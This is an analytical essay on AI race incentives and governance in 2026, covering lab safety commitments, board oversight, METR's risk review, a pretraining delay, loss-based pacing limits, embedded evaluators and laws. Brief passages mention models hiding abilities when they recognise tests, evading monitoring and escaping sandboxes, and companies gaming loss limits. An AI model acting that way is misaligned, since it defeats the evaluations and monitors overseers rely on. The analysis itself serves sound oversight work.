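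The company may have made the promise three years earlier, when it had few customers and L was 5. At a 10% risk it would have stopped even without the promise, since 10 is more than 5. The promise therefore seemed to require no sacrifice, and it attracted recruits and goodwill at once. It changes the company's decision only when L rises above 10, and by then different people may have to keep it.

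K resembles P, the public penalty for going ahead, except that K applies only to a launch that breaks the promise, while P applies to any launch, however safe the system is. If the promise makes launching conditional on a test result, the decision still depends on the evidence.

K is smaller when outsiders can't tell whether the company has broken its promise. If the company would lose 40 from a clear breach, but vague wording leaves only a one-in-four chance that anyone recognises it, K is 10 and the company goes ahead. K is also small if the company can change the promise. If it would lose only 8 by rewriting its policy, it will do that rather than break the policy and lose 40. One remedy is a notice period. If changes apply only to models whose training starts at least six months later, the company can't rewrite its policy to allow next week's launch.

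The company can also reduce L before the pressure arrives, by keeping more cash or by not announcing launch dates. If L is 18 instead of 30, K only needs to exceed 8. This may be easier, since a company has more control over its own contracts than over how angry people will be.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable aspect as a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build stronger models outstrips its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In May 2025 Anthropic still summarised the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate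 safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

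In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, because he trusts his judgement beforehand more than his judgement once they start to sing. Anthropic could fairly answer that its own judgement in 2023 was not very good. It had set thresholds before anyone knew how to test for them, and by 2026 its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. That is a better argument for improving the thresholds than for giving up the pledge to pause, because Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023 and the pledge was worth little unless the company would keep it under competition.

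Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME he worried that without fixed triggers the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly. It presented the new version as a way to increase transparency and accountability, and added a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside review. Outsiders can learn more from these than from the old pledge, but none of them obliges the company to stop.

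An appendix about competitors still contains a narrower promise. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a LessWrong post depicting the policy in an imagined crisis, quotes Anthropic's promise to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it had a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or had used up its lead. This promise is easier to keep because a company that is ahead loses less by waiting. If L is 12 while Anthropic leads, a K of just over 2 is enough at a 10% risk. But the promise gives no protection when the leading companies are level, which is when most models of races predict the greatest danger.

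Anthropic's 2023 policy had already warned that the framework would "evolve over time". After version 3.0, Anthropic revised the framework four more times between 2 April and 8 July 2026. These revisions may simply correct mistakes, and outsiders can follow them in the public change log. But frequent revision also makes rewriting look ordinary, which lowers K.

K also depends on who is watching. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Those allies are among the people most likely to notice a broken promise and care about it. If Anthropic needs their approval less than it used to, it loses less by disappointing them.

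### OpenAI's promises about its rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made the promise because the last stage of development might otherwise become a race that left no time for adequate precautions.

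The clause addresses the problem directly, but K is close to zero. OpenAI alone judges whether a rival shares its values and how near that rival is to success, so nobody else can show that the clause's conditions have been met. Two companies could also each consider itself the more careful one and wait for the other to step aside. Saunders thought the clause mostly unrealistic. In September 2026, when OpenAI welcomed its customers to "the AGI era", Anthropic was nearly level with it and the two were still competing.

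Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

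This reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from another company's model, blocking them in ChatGPT prevents little harm. The reasoning fails for loss of control, because a model that breaks out of its sandbox adds danger regardless of what a rival has released. Staying more protective than the rival also doesn't set an absolute limit on the risk.

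The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful part of the provision, since a secret adjustment would be a clear breach. But a company can also weaken a policy by leaving something out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the 2025 revision had quietly dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (those given further training on specialised data).

### Who can stop a release

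Written rules work only if someone has the power and courage to enforce them. A safety advisory group can only persuade, and a chief executive who can overrule it faces the commercial pressure directly. A board has more formal power, but OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed how hard that power can be to use.

On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than investors, so they could legally dismiss him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were also expecting to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the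 board.

The directors' legal power was of little use in the crisis once the staff and the main investor opposed them. The board had given employees almost no examples of what Altman had done wrong, and it had no successor they were willing to follow. The crisis didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm's later investigation found that concern about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal.

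A board may find a smaller power more useful than a drastic one. Suppose a release carries an expected harm of 10. If the board can respond only by dismissing the chief executive, at a loss of 60 to the company, it will probably let the release go ahead. If it can postpone that one release at a loss of 8, it has good reason to postpone.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar problem. Its main power is to choose directors, which is too slow to affect a launch next week. In 2023, before Anthropic had public shareholders, the company disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The scaling policy gives the trustees a more practical power by requiring their approval if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because others would create the danger anyway. They can use this power in time, but only if the executives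 admit that this is their reason.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Directors and trustees depend on the company for their information, and an outside reviewer can tell them how good that information is. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's conclusions about misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded in its risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

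METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but for a different reason. It thought the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and it gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason a model's risk is low matters when deciding whether to approve the next one. Good safeguards might also work on a stronger model, but limited ability stops being a protection as models improve. METR estimated that Anthropic was raising its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A director who read only that the risk was low might have approved the next model,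 relying on safeguards that METR did not trust.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could not have discovered this, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers access as well as publishing reports.

The review had no power to stop anything, and it came late, assessing the situation in July when Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. For a review to affect a launch, the reviewer has to see the evidence beforehand, and someone with a vote on the launch has to promise to wait for the reviewer's conclusion.

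### Saunders's principles for people in a race

Saunders proposes eight principles for people who build dangerous technology in competition with others. He prefers general rules to judging each case by its likely consequences, because someone in a race may have false beliefs about the world, or colleagues and self-interest may have distorted their thinking. People should therefore choose rules that limit the damage if their judgment is wrong.

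A company or official can plan an exit strategy, which the scientists of the Manhattan Project lacked when Germany dropped out of the race. An AI company could promise to stop making its models more capable once its nearest rival is a year behind, or once that rival accepts the same outside inspections. Outsiders can check whether either condition has been met, which they couldn't do if the company promised to stop once it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

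Saunders also wants independent people to share in the decision. He asks decision-makers to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and not to hand power to unaccountable people. Some readers of his essay objected that the public often misunderstands technical choices, and that a company trying to answer to everybody may end up explaining nothing. One suggestion was to rely on a small group that, like auditors, examines decisions closely and lets the public see how it works. Another was to ask how many people without a conflict of interest have thought hard about a decision, and how much they agree.

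Another principle forbids imposing serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders first suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms. A reader replied that this would paralyse nearly every honest developer. Saunders then favoured requiring about 95% confidence that an action does more good than harm, after allowing for the decision-maker's bias. Either standard would rule out a launch whose benefits, by the company's own estimate, only just exceed its risks.

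The Cold War supports Saunders's advice to keep accurate knowledge of rivals. In 1958, US intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, it estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The feared "missile gap" did not exist, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, perhaps because nobody had decided in advance how its plans should change if the Soviet force turned out to be smaller.

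"Racing to the Precipice" seems to contradict Saunders, because in its model, a leader who learns that a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. Whether knowledge helps depends on what the leader would have done without it. Suppose a lab needs eight weeks to make a model safe, and its rival is either three or twelve weeks behind. A fearful lab assumes the rival is three weeks behind and launches after three weeks. If it learns that the rival is twelve weeks behind, it can take the full eight, and if it learns that the rival is close, it launches after three weeks as planned. A relaxed lab takes eight weeks unless it learns that the rival is close, so news about the rival can only make it hurry.

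If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic has a reason to stay pessimistic about its competitors, Anthropic is more like the fearful lab, and Saunders's advice would probably make it safer. Either kind of lab can protect itself by setting a minimum testing period that news about a rival may lengthen but never shorten. It should also ask people who don't work on its models to gather this news, since the people who build them have an interest in finding that the race is close.

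### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei announced that pretraining of its next generation of models would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He gives two main reasons, better security for the model's weights and better alignment, in the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He writes that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

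At the same time, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and security work, in addition to the dozens of technical employees it had already moved. The new group includes several of its most senior capabilities leads, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

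The company has also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement and give people time to examine each model before it is used to help build the next. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment that may grow longer, and he recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation.

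It is hard to say how much Anthropic is giving up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Customers keep the existing models, the newest of which were only three weeks old. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI, one of Anthropic's closest rivals, had also delayed training its most powerful models in September. Anthropic was therefore losing less ground than if OpenAI had carried on at full speed.

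Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports, 11 days after the company listed on the stock market. In the LessWrong scenario, a pause cost the company perhaps $2 billion of its value each day, but that pause was a response to a much worse safety failure. One day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay, since many other things affect the price of a newly listed share. Still, the rise suggests that executives may overestimate how much a short delay would lower the share price, which would make L look larger than it is.

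The sharpest criticism is that the delay slows AI down very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay puts back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research goes on, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait does more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout a period of rapid progress. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would increase those delays to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

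These estimates are very uncertain, but they show that a delay that sounds long can have little effect on the pace of AI. That would matter less if the goal were only to protect one model, because six weeks of work could make its weights harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. Lifland wants much more than that, and he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China.

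A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and have planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false statement this public would give employees a reason to expose it. The embedded evaluators could settle this by checking whether the run had been ready to start in November and what the computers were used for instead.

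The staff moves are better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make a sacrifice than the delay is. A company gives up little by postponing a run that wasn't ready, but it gives up more when it takes senior people off its most competitive work, and the first group moved indefinitely. Together with the limits on releases, the moves make it unlikely that Anthropic was only adjusting its timetable, but they don't show that it would accept a delay that made it lose its competitive position.

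January will be a harder test, because the computers will be ready and rivals will have had time to advance. As the condition stands, Anthropic will start the run when it is satisfied, and only Anthropic can tell when that is. It could raise K by publishing a list of the required security measures and the alignment tests that the current models must pass, and by asking the embedded evaluators to confirm the results before the run begins.

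### Rules and channels to agree before a crisis

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, warned in 2017 against making irreversible decisions about the long-term future under strong time pressure, because it expected the result to be catastrophically bad. The warning is quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). MIRI also thought a developer would need a lead large enough to spend substantial time on safety. A single company can't always get such a lead, but it can make some decisions while it still has time.

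Take the lab from the earlier example, which is testing whether its model could help an untrained person make a virus. Before the tests begin, its leaders could sign a rule with these terms:

- The launch moves back four weeks if volunteers using the model complete more than 20% of the steps, or if the test is unfinished.
- The head of testing reports the result to the board's safety committee within a day, without going through the product team.
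- The chief executive can overrule the delay only in writing, and an outside reviewer receives the reasons before the launch.
- Any change to the rule applies from the next model onwards.

Treating an unfinished test as a reason to wait puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch. Boisjoly lost this point the night before the Challenger accident. The direct report addresses the failure at OpenAI in June 2026, when leaders did not understand what staff had found. The lab should also rehearse the procedure with an invented bad result, to check whether staff have the committee's telephone number and whether the product team has already told customers the launch date.

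The 20% threshold is arbitrary and could be too high or too low. If the volunteers reach 21% on steps that anyone could look up, the lab may delay unnecessarily. The written override allows for such cases and leaves a record that the board can examine if the chief executive uses it at every launch.

An official can make similar arrangements with the agency that tests AI models. A minister could agree to hear any serious warning from the testers in person, so that no adviser can soften it. The minister could also have lawyers draft a temporary order in advance, with an end date and a list of the findings that would justify it. A channel for warnings, such as the one agreed between the United States and China, is of limited use without a plan like this.

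Employees need to know where to take a concern before they have one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to give staff who assess catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and it protects those staff from retaliation if they go to the authorities. Saunders argued in 2024 that such protection should cover serious dangers even when a company has broken no law, and SB 53 does this for specific and substantial dangers to the public.

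Staff who deal with outside examiners should ask for written permission that states what they may share and with whom. That would have made the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR easier to settle, whoever was right. Safety researchers can also ask to have their objections recorded in the document given to the person approving a release, so that a manager can't later describe the team as unanimous.

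An employee can also set a personal condition for resigning, such as a launch that ignores a failed test, and tell a trusted colleague about it. Having some savings outside the company's shares makes it easier to follow through. A resignation can have effects outside the company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, and that chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. But an employee can resign only once, and loses access to later test results by doing so.

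## How developers and governments can reduce the pressure on everyone

A company that slows down loses less ground if its rivals slow down too. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading American developers said publicly that they wanted a slower pace, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss how to measure it. By early December the companies had not agreed on a shared limit. A shared limit needs outside checks, because each company would gain by secretly breaking it.

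### How checking changes the incentives

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if others do the same. Suppose two developers each choose between racing and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. With invented numbers, a developer's payoffs are:

| Own choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

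This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both paced.

Now suppose they promise to pace as long as the other does, and let inspectors check. A developer that cheats without being noticed still gets 5. If the inspectors catch it, the other developer starts racing too, and the cheat gets only 2. If inspectors catch cheating with probability q, it pays on average

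5(1 − q) + 2q = 5 − 3q.

Pacing yields 4 when the rival also paces, so cheating is no better once q, the chance of being caught, reaches 1/3. Inspectors can therefore deter violations even if they would miss most of them.

This result assumes that the inspectors raise the alarm early enough for the honest developer to catch up, that the honest developer responds, and that the inspectors never accuse an innocent company. It also assumes that both developers face the same payoffs and know them. If the payoff from racing alone were 8 instead of 5, q would have to reach 2/3. The payoff could rise like this if AI systems begin to build their own successors, because a short secret lead might then grow quickly. False alarms also make the agreement harder to sustain. If there is a 20% chance that a false accusation ends the agreement, the average payoff from honest pacing falls to 3.6, and q must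 reach 47%.

Even with inspectors, a developer needs some trust to join. Pacing against a rival that cheats from the start pays 2q, because the honest developer gets 0 if nobody notices and 2 if the inspectors catch the rival. Racing against the same rival pays 2. The better the inspection, the less confident a developer has to be that its rival will keep the promise:

| Chance of catching a cheat (q) | Confidence needed that the rival will pace |
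|---|---|
| 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 67% | 40% |
| 90% | 11% |

Good inspection therefore matters most to companies that distrust each other, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

### The July statement and September 12

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Some signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, help lead the companies that are competing.

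John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. A developer that sees its rivals' chief scientists sign may become more confident that those rivals would keep a promise to pace their development. But the statement doesn't reduce what a developer could gain by breaking that promise. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

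On the morning of 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The essay proposes three steps: embedded evaluators in each company, common standards and limits on the pace among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz reports that by that evening Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed it. Hassabis added that the details still needed working through.

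The four men had only made separate public statements, though some accounts call these an agreement. They had not defined "slow", set a date or accepted a penalty. In the newsletter post *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Parekh (2026) adds that the head of Microsoft also said yes, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn plenty from today's models. That is a good reason to expect more from a delay now, but governments could still have used those three years to prepare for one by training inspectors and writing rules.

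### Whether the companies are protecting themselves

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was in the lead, which a slowdown could protect.

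Anthropic later delayed its next model, which partly met David Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government. This doesn't resolve Karpf's objection, because a short delay is easier for a leading developer than for one that is behind.

Outsiders can learn more from the text of a proposal than from guesses about its author's motives. A limit on the most capable models restricts the leading companies first and gives others time to catch up, whereas a licence that takes a large legal team to obtain holds back smaller companies and protects the leaders. According to Parekh, the legislation Amodei now proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which is a point in its favour.

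The order in which the parts of a proposal take effect also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's published plan for federal regulation. It finds that the plan describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risks, define thresholds or set up the bodies that assess models. If Congress passed the plan as drafted, companies could escape state rules immediately, years before the federal checks meant to replace them took effect.

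### The problem of competition law

Competing AI developers who agree to slow down may break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to release fewer or weaker products could be one. Safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, even though the association argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

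Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the meantime, companies can act with less legal risk if each sets its own public limit, and they can generally lobby together for a law that would bind them all. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from competition law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has organised for national defence.

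### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

An agreement on pace needs a number that companies can compare. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Competitors can now see more clearly where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki judged shared safety measures to be more urgent.

The number is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that comes next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text the model has not seen before. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it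 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 2.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. It equals the number of equally likely tokens the model would have to choose between to have the same loss.

Pachocki believes most surprising new abilities come from better prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The limits would give each company a stopping condition that outsiders could check,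 but Pachocki leaves the first limit and its milestone to a future industry standard.

The proposal quickly won support. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Altman calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

One practical difficulty, Davidmanheim points out, is that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second appears to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. Inspectors could avoid this by testing all models on the same secret text and dividing each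 one's total loss by the number of letters.

Even a fairer comparison would not capture all progress. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of its progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the models OpenAI released through 2025. It would constrain the company much more today, because loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3. These comparisons are approximate, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and tested the models on a small amount of text.

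### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. The Japanese site oaoage summarises them:

- Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining.
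- A company can change the figure through the way it trains a model or formats the test.
- A limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan supports the first objection by comparing loss with a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
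| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 is less capable than o3 even though it predicts text better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the second objection with an extreme case. A model that could never write the letter Z might be extremely capable, but it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Its loss would therefore be infinite, and it would comply with any limit. An inspector would notice this trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to find, and even experts might disagree about whether an unusual training method was a trick.

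The third objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue goals, and some of the behaviour that preceded the Hugging Face breach first appeared during that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. These are good reasons to limit other things as well as loss, but weaker reasons to have no limit on loss, since better pretraining still makes the later stages more powerful.

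Kaplan wants to combine several measures instead: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data on them with OpenAI and other companies. These measures are closer to the danger but easier to dispute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A model may also hide an ability if it recognises a test, as GPT-6 Astra could when testers told it to. Loss at the end of pretraining is easier to measure because it doesn't require getting the model to do its best.

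A sensible agreement could require a company to stop when it reaches either a loss limit or one of Kaplan's measures. Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements", so the two companies' positions are similar. Both have published their loss curves, but neither has promised to stop at a particular number.

### What embedded evaluators could verify

A limit is worth little if companies report their own results. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment on pace. They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei writes that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, and OpenAI has promised to do the same.

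The access would help much more with some claims than with others:

| A company's claim | What an embedded evaluator could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not start training before January" | Examine computing records and talk to staff | Whether the company used computers the evaluator doesn't know about |
| "Our model is within the loss limit" | Test it on text the company has never seen | Whether the company made it predict badly on purpose |
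| "We monitor our AI agents" | Plant a harmless violation and see who responds | Whether agents can escape in a way nobody has tested |
| "Our model is aligned" | Read failed tests and incident reports that the company hasn't published | How the model will behave in new situations |
| "Our rival is only a month behind" | Examine the company's evidence | What the rival is actually doing |

Even evaluators who miss most violations can make a difference. If an evaluator has a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret training run, the chance of noticing it within four months is 34%, just above the one-third needed in the first example. But an alarm in the fourth month may come too late for the honest company to catch up, so giving evaluators early access is more useful than a thorough review at the end.

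Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent. They suggest that this kind of access is possible, but their results are less encouraging. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings still unresolved, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed. Those supervisors had legal powers, whereas an evaluator who works in a company by invitation may have no power except to publish, which the company may also restrict.

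The contract therefore needs to specify what evaluators may reveal, who pays them and whether the company can remove them. A company might also choose a lenient evaluator, which The Decoder calls "evaluator shopping". In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legislation under which evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would limit the developer's choice. These safeguards would be useful, but Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluators without such a system.

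### The White House accord

The US government also turned to audits, but made them voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding" and leaving open later legislation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

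On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines were still ahead in early December, so most of what the accord requires had been promised but not yet done.

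The auditors are due a month before the standards they will need. A company could meet the first deadline by renaming a team and signing a contract. Deadlines tend to favor documents over safe systems because documents are easier to count. An auditor who checked only that OpenAI had a written procedure for reporting alerts might have passed the company in June 2026, when staff received an alert but leaders did not understand what had happened.

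The January standards could avoid this by requiring a demonstration. For example, an auditor could plant a harmless sign of a breach and measure how long it takes to reach someone with the power to stop the test. The company would then have to fix any failure before its next major release. Even a formal deadline has some value, because a company that misses it has to explain why. But the announced deadlines cover how companies check their systems and do not limit how fast companies develop new ones.

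### Law as a forcing function in the other direction

A law can push a company towards caution, countering the pressure to rush when a rival launches. Suppose the companies in the first example have no agreement, but a law fines any developer that races. If the authorities catch racing with probability q and the fine is F, the expected fine is q × F. Once it exceeds 2, pacing is the dominant strategy, so a company doesn't need to trust its rival. With a 50% chance of being caught, the fine has to be more than 4, almost as much as the 5 a developer gets by racing alone.

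Existing fines are much too small for this. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. At Anthropic's reported annual revenue rate of $65 billion, the company takes in that much about every eight minutes. These laws are better at bringing information into the open, as the table shows:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it can compel | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
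| White House accord | Signed; first deadline 31 December | Nothing directly in court | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework and following it; reporting critical incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed; due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar publications; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | No |
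| Amodei's proposed federal law | An outline | Risk assessments, outside tests and a waiting period | Yes, both training and release |

SB 53 makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own published framework. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force and makes a secret breach riskier. But the company can still openly lower its standards by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

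Amodei's outline of 30 November goes much further. It rests on five principles:

- A company must assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers must test the models and can block both training and release.
- Every frontier developer must accept embedded evaluators.
- A company must wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
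- A company may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security.

The first principle would cover models that never reach the public. The last principle would put the burden of proof on the developer, which existing laws do not do. It is the hardest to write because someone has to decide how much progress in safety matches a given gain in capability. If the thresholds are vague, companies and officials will argue about them under the same pressure as before.

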